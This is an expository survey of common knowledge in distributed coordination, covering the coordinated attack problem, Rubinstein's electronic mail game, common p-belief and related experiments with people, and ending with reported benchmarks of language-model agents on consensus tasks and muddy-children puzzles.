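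1. Suppose s holds. What an agent does depends only on its own history and its clock. So agent 1 also switches in every world that it can't tell from the actual one.
2. The protocol is correct, so agent 2 switches in all those worlds too. Agent 1 therefore knows s.
3. Agent 2 knows s for the same reason. So whenever s holds, everyone knows it (s → Es).
4. By the induction rule, s is common knowledge whenever it holds (s → Cs).

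Unreliable messages can't produce this common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe communication as not guaranteed if it is always possible that no further message will arrive, and if an agent that hears nothing can't rule out that nobody is receiving its messages either. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time without any messages. Without messages the agents don't switch, so it can't be common knowledge that they are switching, and therefore they never switch.

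The theorem allows common knowledge that doesn't depend on messages. If both agents can read the same accurate clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Likewise, if the operator has built the rule "switch at midnight on 1 March" into both agents, they can switch together without exchanging messages. They run into difficulty when they have to make or change a plan while running, for instance if agent 1 discovers at ten to midnight that the backup has failed and needs to call off the switch.

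Giving up simultaneity doesn't help either. Halpern and Moses prove that neither agent ever switches, even under a protocol that guarantees only that if one switches, the other eventually will too. The channel may fail for good at any point, so an agent that switches can never be sure that the other will learn of it.

### Certain delivery, uncertain delay

The same theorem about common knowledge holds if every message arrives but there is no limit on how long it may take, since a message that hasn't arrived yet looks no different from a lost one. Common knowledge can fail to arise even when the delay is at most one second. In an example adapted from Halpern and Moses, agent 1 sends a message that doesn't mention the time. It is common knowledge that the message arrives either at once or after exactly one second.

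- Agent 2 knows about the message as soon as it arrives.
- Agent 1 must allow for the slow case. It knows that agent 2 has the message only one second after sending it.
- Agent 2 must allow for the fast case, in which agent 1 sent the message at the very moment it arrived. So agent 2 has to wait one second after the arrival before it knows that agent 1 knows that it has the message.
- The arrival may itself have come one second after sending. So agent 1 has to wait until two seconds after sending before it knows that agent 2 has got this far.

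Each further level of "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows" takes another second. After an hour the agents have reached 3,600 levels, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so they never attain it.

The delay prevents common knowledge only because its length is uncertain. If every message took exactly one second, and this were common knowledge, the message would become common knowledge one second after agent 1 sent it. The same would happen if the agents shared an accurate clock and agent 1 wrote the sending time in the message. Agent 1 still wouldn't know whether the message had been fast or slow, but after one second both agents would know it had arrived.

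The fixed-point definition implies that when φ is common knowledge, each agent knows that it is. Common knowledge must therefore begin for all of them at the same instant, and something in each agent's state has to change at that instant. Real machines start at slightly uncertain times and send messages with slightly uncertain delays. Halpern and Moses prove that in a system with such imprecision, no fact can become common knowledge if it wasn't at the start. They point out that this applies to people too. The muddy children don't all take in their father's words at exactly the same moment, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge.

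Computers and people nevertheless coordinate all the time, partly, according to Halpern and Moses, because it is often safe to act *as if* a fact were common knowledge. In the example, agent 1 could treat its message as common knowledge when sending it, and agent 2 when receiving it. Agent 1 would then be wrong for up to a second. Designers of distributed databases call this interval a "window of vulnerability", during which different sites may hold inconsistent records. The assumption is harmless if neither agent ever receives information that contradicts it. As a precaution, the shop could accept no orders for a second or two around the switch, so that the two agents could not use different formats for the same order.

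### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

The rest of the explanation is that most joint actions don't have to be exactly simultaneous. Halpern and Moses define three weaker states of knowledge by taking the equation Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ), replacing E ("everyone knows now") with a looser condition on when each agent knows, and again taking the greatest fixed point.

| State of knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows now" | A channel that provides it | Joint action that it supports |
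|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within ε (Cᵋ) | Each agent knows at some moment in an interval of length ε around the present | All agents receive each message within ε of one another | All act within ε of one another |
| Timestamped common knowledge (Cᵀ) | Each agent knows when its own clock shows T | Every message arrives before any clock shows T | All act when their own clocks show T |
| Eventual common knowledge (C^◇) | Each agent knows at some time in the run | Every message arrives in the end, with no limit on the delay | All act sooner or later |

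Timestamped common knowledge suits the shop. Suppose messages take at most two seconds and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. Agent 1 sends a message at 23:50 on its own clock, giving the time and proposing to switch at midnight. Both agents will have the message well before either clock shows midnight. Each agent switches when its own clock shows midnight, so the two switches are at most one second apart. Halpern and Moses show more generally that timestamped common knowledge amounts to ordinary common knowledge if all clocks agree exactly, and implies common knowledge within ε if the clocks are within ε of one another.

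These states lack some of the properties of knowledge. Common knowledge within ε implies only that the fact is true at some moment within ε of now, so the fact may be false now. During the second around the switch, each agent may first know that the old format is in use and then know that it isn't. In that case, everyone knows both contradictory facts "within a second".

If message delays have no upper limit, messages can create eventual common knowledge but not common knowledge within any fixed time margin. If the channel can lose messages, they can't create even eventual common knowledge, which is why the agents can't guarantee that both will switch sooner or later. Suppose every acknowledgement happens to get through, forever. For each k, the agents will eventually know the proposal to depth k. But the next message could always be lost, so neither agent can ever know that the series will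 continue. Halpern and Moses use this case to show that eventual common knowledge is stronger than eventually reaching every finite depth of knowledge.

### Common knowledge between events

Gonczarowski and Moses argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2024) that the traditional definition of common knowledge is flawed because it requires simultaneity. Under that definition, nothing people say in an online meeting ever becomes common knowledge, because connection delays vary by milliseconds. Yet it is hard to see why this should change how anyone in the meeting acts.

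Their definition concerns what each agent knows when a particular event occurs, where the event is one the agent can observe, such as sending or receiving a message. Let ψ₁ be such an event for agent 1 and ψ₂ one for agent 2, and let "at ψ₁" mean "when ψ₁ occurs". A fact φ is common knowledge between agent 1 at ψ₁ and agent 2 at ψ₂ if both events occur at some time in the history, and if agent 1 at ψ₁ knows φ, knows that agent 2 at ψ₂ knows φ, knows that agent 2 at ψ₂ knows that agent 1 at ψ₁ knows φ, and so on without end. When nobody's knowledge changes over time, this is equivalent to the traditional definition.

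In the example with the one-second delay, ψ₁ is the sending of the message and ψ₂ is its arrival. When agent 1 sends the message, it knows that the message will arrive and that agent 2 will then know agent 1 sent it. When agent 2 receives the message, it knows that agent 1 knew this on sending it. None of this depends on how long the message takes, so neither agent has to wait for further levels of knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses describe a carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours but always arrives. Its note is common knowledge between the sender at departure and the recipient at arrival.

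They also prove that a message's content becomes common knowledge between sending and receipt if and only if the two events *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. This amounts to guaranteed delivery. If the channel may lose the message, there is a history in which agent 1 sends it and agent 2 never receives it, so the result does not help the generals with the unreliable messenger. Timestamped common knowledge is a special case, in which each agent's event is that its own clock shows T.

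With this definition, Gonczarowski and Moses recover several results that couldn't be applied when timing was uncertain. One is Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that they disagree. It again holds for facts that don't change over time. The restriction is necessary because a sender who is certain on Monday that it's raining doesn't disagree with a recipient who is certain on Tuesday that it's not.

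In another version of the generals' problem, the messenger is reliable. Two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are favourable, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are favourable and sends the messenger, who takes between one and two hours to reach the other. The generals have no accurate clocks, but both can recognise sundown. Traditional common knowledge doesn't arise before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, the first general has common knowledge when she sends the messenger and the second when the messenger arrives, so each can begin to prepare then. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that this holds for a large family of such games, with various channels and delays. If a failed attack is ruinous, the best strategy for both generals is to attack as soon as they have common knowledge, in the new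 sense, that conditions are favourable and that both are still in time.

The new definition doesn't let the agents do anything they couldn't do before. The generals attack simultaneously because both can see the sun go down, and they have common knowledge only that both will be ready. In the shop, the definition justifies each agent in starting to prepare when it sends or receives the plan, but the agents still need clocks or some other common signal to make the switch itself.

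### Ten per cent loss and three copies

Suppose the channel loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Agent 1 sends "switch at midnight" three times and then switches at midnight whatever happens. Agent 2 switches at midnight if it has received at least one copy. They fail to switch together only if the channel loses all three copies, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. With five copies, the probability is one in 100,000.

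The plan is not common knowledge here. Agent 1 never learns whether any copy arrived, so it doesn't know that agent 2 knows about the plan, and knowledge fails at the second level. The agents can still coordinate because agent 1 has dropped the generals' condition that neither will act without being sure the other will. Whether a risk of one in a thousand is acceptable depends on how bad a mismatch would be, which is the subject of the electronic mail game.

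An acknowledgement would hardly reduce the risk of a mismatch. Suppose agent 2 replies with three copies of an acknowledgement, and agent 1 now switches only if it receives at least one copy. The agents mismatch if the plan arrives but the acknowledgement doesn't, which has probability 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999. Agent 2 is now the one that may switch alone. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that neither switches.

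The figure of one in a thousand depends on the losses being independent. If the channel fails completely for 10 per cent of the time, in stretches of several minutes, three copies sent within a second will nearly always all arrive or all be lost, and the agents will mismatch about one time in ten. Spreading the copies over an hour would be better.

In the worst case, an opponent chooses which messages to lose and can remove all three copies. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch showed how machines can limit the damage with randomness of their own, a method Lehnherr and Rajsbaum have now analysed in terms of knowledge. One machine secretly draws a random whole number from 1 to R, the key, and includes it in its messages. For R rounds the machines tell one another everything they have seen. Each keeps a count and raises it when it learns that the others have reached the same count. At the end, a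 machine acts if it knows the key, knows that all were ready, and has a count that has reached the key. The counts of two machines never differ by more than one, so for any pattern of losses there is at most one value of the key for which some machines act and others don't. An opponent who can't see the key therefore has at most a 1/R chance of causing a mismatch.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that this count corresponds to a depth of knowledge, the number of times "everyone knows" can stand in front of a fact. They also close a small gap left by Varghese and Lynch, whose algorithm achieves a risk of 1/R but whose proof rules out only risks below 1/(R + 1). Reducing the risk to one in a thousand against such an opponent therefore takes about 1,000 rounds, while on the channel with independent losses it takes three copies.

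### Language-model agents that try to agree

Experimenters have tested whether agents built on language models can agree by exchanging messages. In two such studies, messages arrived in synchronised rounds and none got lost. The impossibility results don't apply under those conditions, so the agents' failures to agree must come from the agents themselves or their instructions.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as a valid consensus only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

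In 600 runs without saboteurs, the agents reached a valid consensus only 41.6 per cent of the time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Across both models, success fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Most failures were timeouts. Even with no saboteurs present, warning Qwen3-14B that there might be some lowered its success rate from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent. When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, even one made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs prevented agreement but rarely led the group to an invalid number.

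A very short program could solve the version without saboteurs. After the first round every agent has seen every number, so each can adopt the smallest and vote to stop. The language-model agents lacked a rule of this kind that they all knew the others would follow. They were instructed to look at what most agents were proposing and to help the group converge, which gives little guidance when all the starting numbers differ. This is close to the situation Sierra Miranda and Studer analysed, where two agents know each other's values but need common knowledge of the strategy for choosing between them. The results are weak evidence about stronger models, since both Qwen models are small and belong to the same family.

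*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller et al., 2025) tested ten models, including the leading models of spring 2025, on five classic problems from distributed computing. The agents formed networks of 4, 8 or 16, and each could write only to its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gave a final answer, and the group succeeded only if all the answers fitted together. For consensus and leader election, the agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. This gave every agent time to hear from every other.

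| Task | What the group has to do | Share of networks solved, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose 0 or all choose 1 | 67% to 100% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent says it is the leader | 19% to 100% |
| Matching | Neighbours form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | 12% to 75% |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has one at either end, with none to spare | 7% to 73% |
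| Colouring | Choose groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one | 5% to 62% |

Consensus was much easier here than in the number game. The agents had only two values to choose from, no starting values to give up and no need to agree on when to stop. Copies of the same model may also tend to pick the same value without discussion, and a group that succeeded this way would get full marks. In the three hardest tasks, each agent had to fit its choice to its neighbours' particular choices. Network size also mattered. When Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheaper models, in networks of 20 to 100 agents, it solved almost nothing at 100.

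The transcripts show agents acting on outdated information. In a matching task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two neighbours, Kyle and Dorothy, told each other in round 2 that they were going to pair with someone else. Both of those pairings fell through, but each still believed the other was taken, so neither wrote to the other again and both finished without a partner. In other cases, an agent settled on a strategy in its private reasoning and followed it to the end without telling its neighbours.

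One failure closely resembles the generals' problem. Four agents, all connected to one another, had to choose coordinators, and three of them had agreed on a correct solution with three coordinators. In the last round the fourth, Jeremy, wrongly announced that all links ran through him and that he should be the only coordinator. Everyone received the message. Two agents accepted it, but the third, Danielle, noticed the contradiction and kept to the old plan. The agents had no rounds left to find out who had accepted the change, and their final answers were inconsistent.

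### Delivery and shared understanding

The theory of coordinated attack treats a message as something that either arrives or doesn't. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents built on language models break three assumptions that classical theories of coordination usually make:

- The same input can produce different outputs, since a language model draws its output from a probability distribution.
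- Messages are ordinary sentences with no formal type. A receiver can expect something roughly of the right form most of the time, but has no guarantee of it.
- Meanings can drift over several rounds, even if no single message contains an obvious error.

They argue for these points but don't measure how often each occurs. They do cite a study by Cemri and colleagues, which examined more than 1,600 records of such systems at work and traced 79 per cent of the failures to problems of specification and coordination rather than to limits of the underlying models.

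The first point undermines a step in the proof that joint action implies common knowledge. The proof assumes that an agent with the same history always does the same thing. If agent 2 switches in only 98 of 100 runs after receiving the same messages, agent 1 can't be certain that it will switch, even if the channel is perfect and agent 1 knows every word agent 2 has read. One remedy is to have the language model decide only whether to accept the plan, and leave the switch to an ordinary program that always carries out an accepted plan.

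The other two points concern what the agents learn from a message that has arrived. Suppose that "switch to the new format at midnight" reaches agent 2 over a channel that never fails. The fact that agent 1 sent these words is then common knowledge between sending and receipt, in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense. But the plan may not be common knowledge. Agent 1 may mean midnight in London, while agent 2, whose server is in New York, takes it to mean midnight in New York, five hours later. For the plan to be common knowledge, agent 1 would have to rule out that agent 2 reads the message differently, and delivery alone isn't enough for that. This is why Lewis required agents to share standards of reasoning and background information.

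Agents sometimes share enough background to coordinate with very little communication. In one transcript from Grötschla and colleagues, an agent called Henry opened a colouring task by sending his neighbours the number 42 as his "priority" and asking for theirs, without explanation. Kyle, a neighbour running on the same model, correctly guessed that Henry had in mind a standard method in which agents choose their colours in order of priority, and replied with a number. An agent unfamiliar with the method might not have known how to respond to the same message.

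An acknowledgement can reveal a misunderstanding only if it contains more than the word "received". If agent 2 replies "I will start writing format 7 at 00:00 New York time", agent 1 can see the mistake and correct it. A fixed format with fields for the version, the time and the time zone would prevent this mistake, and requiring agents to read their messages before acting would ensure that agent 2 sees the correction. The agents would still need to interpret the fields the same way. If agent 1 thinks the time is when the change begins and agent 2 thinks it is when the change must be complete, they can exchange identical, valid records and still switch at different times.

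## The electronic mail game

In the coordinated attack problem, the generals refuse to take any risk, so what they stand to gain or lose doesn't matter. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into a game with payoffs, where a player may accept a risk if the expected gain is large enough. The players still never coordinate, no matter how many messages get through.

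The shop's two agents can play this game. Normally they do best if both keep the old record format, but occasionally a fault makes that format useless, and then they do best if both switch to the new one. Only agent 1 can detect the fault. An agent gains M if both make the right choice, and loses L if it switches alone.

| An agent's choice | The other's choice | Payoff without a fault | Payoff with a fault |
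|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | M | 0 |
| Keep | Switch | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | Keep | −L | −L |
| Switch | Switch | 0 | M |

Rubinstein assumes that L is greater than M and that the probability of a fault is below one half. If there is a fault, agent 1's computer automatically emails agent 2's. Every email that arrives triggers an automatic reply, but the channel loses each email with probability ε, and the exchange ends at the first loss. On average, nine emails arrive if ε = 0.1 and 999 if ε = 0.001. Each agent sees how many emails its own computer has sent and then chooses once whether to keep or switch.

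### Why the agents never switch

If the fault were common knowledge, both agents could switch and gain M. After k emails have arrived, they know about the fault only to depth k. The following induction shows that no value of k is large enough for them to switch.

1. If there is no fault, agent 1 knows this and keeps the old format, which does at least as well as switching whatever agent 2 does.
2. Suppose agent 2 has received nothing. Either there is no fault, or there is one and the channel lost the first email. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, these cases have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49ε. With ε = 0.1, agent 2 is then 91 per cent sure that there is no fault and that agent 1 will keep the old format. So agent 2 keeps it too.
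3. Suppose agent 1 has detected a fault but received no reply. If the channel lost its email, agent 2 is in the position of step 2 and will keep the old format. Agent 1 thinks this more likely than not, so it also keeps the old format.
4. Suppose agent 2 has received one email and nothing since. If the channel lost its reply, agent 1 is in the position of step 3 and will keep the old format. Agent 2 thinks this more likely than not, and so on for any number of emails.

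The phrase "more likely than not" comes from Bayes' rule. There are two ways for agent 1 to end up without a reply. Either the channel lost its email, with probability ε, or the email arrived and the channel lost the reply, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that it lost the email is therefore

ε ÷ (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This is about 0.53 for ε = 0.1, so agent 1 can be at most 47 per cent sure that agent 2 will switch. The calculation is the same at every later step.

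Whether 47 per cent is enough depends on the payoffs. When there is a fault, an agent that keeps the old format gets 0. If it switches, and the other agent switches with probability q, it can expect qM − (1 − q)L. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if q is at least L/(L + M).

| | L = 20, M = 10 | L = 10, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief needed to switch | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Highest belief possible without a reply | 0.47 | 0.47 |
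| Expected payoff from switching at that belief | −5.8 | +4.2 |

With L = 20 and M = 10, the induction holds and the agents never switch. A more reliable channel wouldn't help. As ε falls, the probability an agent assigns to its last email having arrived approaches one half but never reaches it, and switching requires a probability above one half whenever L exceeds M.

The payoffs L = 10 and M = 20 violate Rubinstein's assumption, so the induction fails at step 3. Suppose agent 1 switches whenever there is a fault, and agent 2 switches whenever it has received at least one email. If agent 1 gets no reply, it still expects to gain 4.2 by switching. If it gets a reply, it knows that agent 2 will switch. Once agent 2 receives an email, it knows that agent 1 will switch. Without one, it should keep the old format, since there is probably no fault. Neither agent has a reason to depart from this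 plan, and when there is a fault they switch together 90 per cent of the time. They could still fail to coordinate, because if each expects the other always to keep the old format, neither gains by switching. In general, the induction fails when L is less than (1 − ε)M.

### The harm done by confirmations

The agents would do better with less communication. Take L = 20, M = 10 and ε = 0.1 again, and suppose the software sends one email and no replies. Agent 1 is 90 per cent sure that the email arrived, well above the two thirds it needs, so it can switch with an expected payoff of 7. When there is a fault, the agents switch together 90 per cent of the time.

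If agent 2's computer sends one reply and agent 1 doesn't get it, agent 1's confidence falls to 47 per cent and it keeps the old format. Agent 2 can still switch when the email arrives, because it is 90 per cent sure that its reply will get through. But both messages must now arrive for the agents to switch together, which happens only 81 per cent of the time. If the software sends up to N emails, the agents switch together with probability 0.9ᴺ at best, because each extra confirmation is another message whose absence can make an agent back out. That probability is 35 per cent for ten emails and about half of one per cent for fifty. With unlimited replies, neither agent ever switches, so both would gain if agent 1 could commit itself to switching whether or not it saw a reply.

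The induction also assumes that the agents reason perfectly and expect the same of each other. Suppose agent 2 doesn't think that far ahead and switches after five or more emails. If agent 1 expects this, its best choice is to switch once it has five replies, because it then knows that agent 2 has received at least five emails. On a channel that loses one email in a thousand, both will switch in 99 per cent of faults. Agent 2 could do slightly better by waiting for a sixth email, and agent 1 could respond by waiting for a sixth reply. The conclusion that they never switch requires both to continue this reasoning without end, so in this game common knowledge that both agents are rational helps to prevent coordination.

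Researchers have also changed the rules for sending messages. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold if players choose whether to communicate. But Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that when emails are costly or voluntary, the players coordinate in some equilibria after finitely many messages.

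### Common p-belief

The email game suggests that the number of levels of mutual knowledge is a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, used probability instead. Common p-belief has the same infinite series of levels as common knowledge, but each level requires only belief with probability at least p. When p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

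Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent definition that avoids the endless list. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone believes the fact with probability at least p whenever that event happens.

With a single email and no replies, the event is the email's arrival. When the email arrives, agent 2 is certain that it has, and agent 1 believes so with probability 0.9. Both then know about the fault, so the fault is common 0.9-belief. If agent 1 sends three copies, as in the last section, and at least one arrives, the fault is common 0.999-belief.

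With unlimited automatic replies, the arrival of the first email is 0.47-evident, because agent 1 believes the email arrived with a probability of only 0.47 if no reply comes. The same is true of every later email, including the hundredth, because its sender may get no reply. The fault is therefore never common ½-belief, even when the agents know about it to depth 100.

For the agents to switch together, the fault has to be common p-belief with p at least L/(L + M). A single email is enough whether this threshold is one third or two thirds, but unlimited replies are enough only at one third. The agents can therefore tolerate some doubt, and the payoffs determine how much. The calculation changes with more players, as in the four-player stag hunt discussed below.

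When p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, applies this result to musicians standing in a circle. They can all see one another and hear the same beat, so each recognises that the others have heard it. The paper treats whether this is common knowledge in the strict sense as a separate question, and argues that the musicians need less than that to play together.

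### Does anyone have common knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether common knowledge ever exists outside models. One reason for doubt is that when a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so a fact isn't common knowledge if even one person can't rule out that another misheard it. Common p-belief can survive such doubts if they are small enough.

Harvey Lederman has argued that common knowledge fails even when two ideally rational people look at the same object in plain sight. Sbardolini (2024) sets out the argument in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*. Two people look at a sailboat whose mast is three metres tall, and it seems obvious to both that the mast is taller than one metre. But if the mast looks three metres tall to one of them, then for all she knows, it looks slightly shorter to the other, say 2.99 metres. If it does, then for all he knows, it looks 2.98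 metres tall to her. After 200 such steps, the argument reaches a case in which the mast looks only one metre tall. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre.

This is the same kind of chain of worlds as in the generals' problem. Lederman's argument also extends to probabilistic belief, for much the same reason as in the email game. Suppose that all heights were equally likely beforehand and that errors are equally likely in either direction. If the two people have common p-belief, there must be a lowest apparent height at which they still have it. Someone to whom the mast looks exactly that tall thinks there is about a one-half chance that it looks shorter to the other person, so p can't be much above one half.

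The chain works only if every intermediate height is possible. If both people know that masts in this harbour are either half a metre or three metres tall, errors of a centimetre can't lead from one height to the other. Daniel Immerman similarly objects that people sometimes know that things could not have appeared otherwise. Richmond Thomason replies to sceptics more generally that whether someone has knowledge depends on context, and that far-fetched possibilities often don't matter. Daniel Greco objects to the sceptical conclusion because it would force us to reject explanations in linguistics and economics that appeal to common knowledge.

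Sbardolini accepts the sceptics' conclusion for ordinary people but thinks that ideally rational people can have common knowledge. Such people would be very unlike us. If a mast looked three metres tall to one of them, she would know that it didn't look shorter to another. By Aumann's theorem, they also couldn't openly disagree if they had started from the same prior probabilities. Sbardolini therefore rejects the common view that they are simplified versions of us, as a frictionless plane is a simplified table top. As friction decreases, a sliding object behaves more and more like one on a frictionless plane, but greater depth of mutual knowledge never brings the players in the email game any closer to switching. Sbardolini compares common knowledge to the assumption in some theories of boiling that a teapot contains infinitely many molecules. He thinks common knowledge can help explain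 how coordination is possible but doesn't predict how people will behave.

This contrast with friction depends on measuring closeness by depth. If the agents send one email without replies, the fault becomes common p-belief with p = 1 − ε, and the chance that they switch together rises steadily towards 1 as the channel improves. If closeness is measured by p instead, common knowledge is much more like a frictionless plane than Sbardolini allows, at least in this game.

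Agents do not always need common knowledge to coordinate. The proof about coordinated attack shows that agents guaranteed to act simultaneously must have it, but agents that accept some risk can coordinate without it, as the single email shows. Some organisms coordinate without reasoning about one another at all. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm at the same time by responding to the full moon (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026, *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*).

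### Experiments with people

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), the psychologist Kyle Thomas and three colleagues tested how people respond to different levels of knowledge. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, they ran four experiments with 1,033 people. Participants played an online game in pairs, as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to earn more by working together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together was worthwhile only on days when hot dog prices were high.

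The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes how the bakers learned the price. The shares in the table are the approximate figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015).

| Kind of knowledge | What the baker was told | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A messenger has told the baker the price, but not the butcher | 15% |
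| Shared, second level | The butcher also knows the price, but doesn't know that the baker does | 50% |
| Shared, third level | The butcher knows that the baker knows, but doesn't know that the baker knows that the butcher knows | 50% |
| Common | A loudspeaker has announced the price to everyone | 85% |

The 50 per cent is a single figure for both kinds of shared knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science puts it at just under half, and the figure for private knowledge at about 10 per cent.

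Perfect reasoners would behave differently from the participants. A butcher who doesn't know that the baker has heard the price has little reason to make hot dogs. A baker at the second level knows this about the butcher, so the baker shouldn't make buns. The same reasoning applies one level higher. Yet about half the participants took the risk with shared knowledge. If these shares are a fair guide to what a partner will do, a player who needs to be two thirds sure that the partner will take the risk should take it only after a loudspeaker announcement. A player who needs to be one third sure should also take it with shared knowledge.

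The experiments show that public announcements have a large effect, but they don't show that people reason through levels of knowledge when they hear one. De Freitas and colleagues point out that an announcement might prompt people to coordinate without this reasoning, as the full moon prompts coral to spawn at the same time. They therefore asked people what the characters in a story knew about each other.

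In their first study, 60 participants read stories, including one about two neighbours, Edward and Sally, who see a car crash. In different versions, the neighbours saw it together, Sally learned privately that Edward had seen it, or each knew that the other knew without any public event. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the neighbours had seen the crash together, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for the belief that it had happened, and fell only to 72.5 for a belief with six levels of "she knows that I know".

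Participants then saw a sentence with 18 such levels, too many to follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that the neighbours had this knowledge however long the chain became, the second thought that they didn't, and the third thought there was no way to tell. When the crash was public, 63.3 per cent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3 per cent when only Sally knew that the other had seen it. In a second study, 57 people saw cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. Here 89.5 per cent agreed with the first commentator when the guards could see each other, and 17.5 per cent when they could not.

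De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people treat a public event as a reason to attribute knowledge at any depth, without working out each level. This fits the fixed-point definition of common knowledge and Lewis's idea of a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe. Their conclusion doesn't refute Lederman, since people could draw this inference even if it were invalid. The samples are small, and participants judged what other people knew without having to act on it.

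According to Sbardolini, experiments with the email game itself haven't settled how people play it. The mistakes participants made in the two studies suggest one reason people may do better than Rubinstein's players. Even when neither guard could see the other, participants rated beliefs about what the other guard knew at 30 to 36 out of 100, although nothing in the cartoon supported those beliefs. Someone who mistakes shared knowledge for common knowledge will take the risk too early, but will still succeed if the other player makes the same mistake.

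## Language models tested on muddy-children puzzles

The people in these experiments didn't behave like ideal reasoners, and language models don't always either. Muddy-children puzzles are convenient for measuring how far a model falls short, because a short program can compute the right answer to any version.

For an early test called *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) generated puzzles about two or three people who hear public announcements. The model had to judge whether a statement about what one of them could now know was true or false. In some puzzles the people had mud on their foreheads. In others the room also had a mirror, or each person had drawn a card that only certain people had seen. A program that checks possible worlds supplied the answers. Each kind of puzzle had 400 statements, half of them true.

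GPT-3 models with up to 174 billion parameters did not clearly improve with size or reliably beat guessing. Two researchers who tried the puzzles got 94 per cent right, and most of their mistakes came from confusing "knows that" with "knows whether". GPT-4, then the newest model, solved 14 of 20 puzzles. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 17. In one puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong, two people are told that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 repeated this announcement but then concluded that one of them, Robert, couldn't know whether everyone's forehead was muddy.

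### Seven stories and two kinds of sight

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) asked whether newer models work out the answer or recognise the puzzle and apply its usual solution, which they call pattern-based reasoning. To tell these apart, they varied the story and what each agent can see.

Three of the seven stories are classics that were probably in the models' training data: the muddy children, the wise men, and the islanders who don't know their own eye colour. Gabay and colleagues invented the other four. In one, a warden puts a green or red lanyard round each tenant's neck to show whether the tenant's home has passed a safety inspection. In another, a coach gives each gymnast a list of the other gymnasts who have reached the final.

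Every puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. A single prompt gives the story, the announcement that at least q agents are muddy (or have green lanyards, and so on), what the model's agent sees, and how everyone answered in earlier rounds. The model must then answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether its own agent is muddy. In 100 of the puzzles, each agent sees all the others, as in the standard version. In another 100, a random table of zeros and ones specifies who can see whom. Each puzzle appears in all seven stories, for a total of 1,400.

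Gabay and colleagues asked the question only in the deciding round, the first in which the agent can work out its own state. Before that round, the right answer is always "I don't know". After it, the agent has already answered, so a model could use the history in the prompt without reasoning about it.

Of the nine models tested, four did no better than guessing on the standard muddy-children puzzles. GPT-4 and Mistral Small each scored 52 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48 and OLMo 3 46. The table shows the other five. The scores are macro-F1, the average of separate scores for "Yes" and "No". Each of these combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the puzzles with that answer it answers correctly. A perfect model scores 1, one that tosses a coin between "Yes" and "No" scores about 0.5, and one that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

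| Model | Full sight, classic stories | Full sight, new stories | Partial sight, classic stories | Partial sight, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

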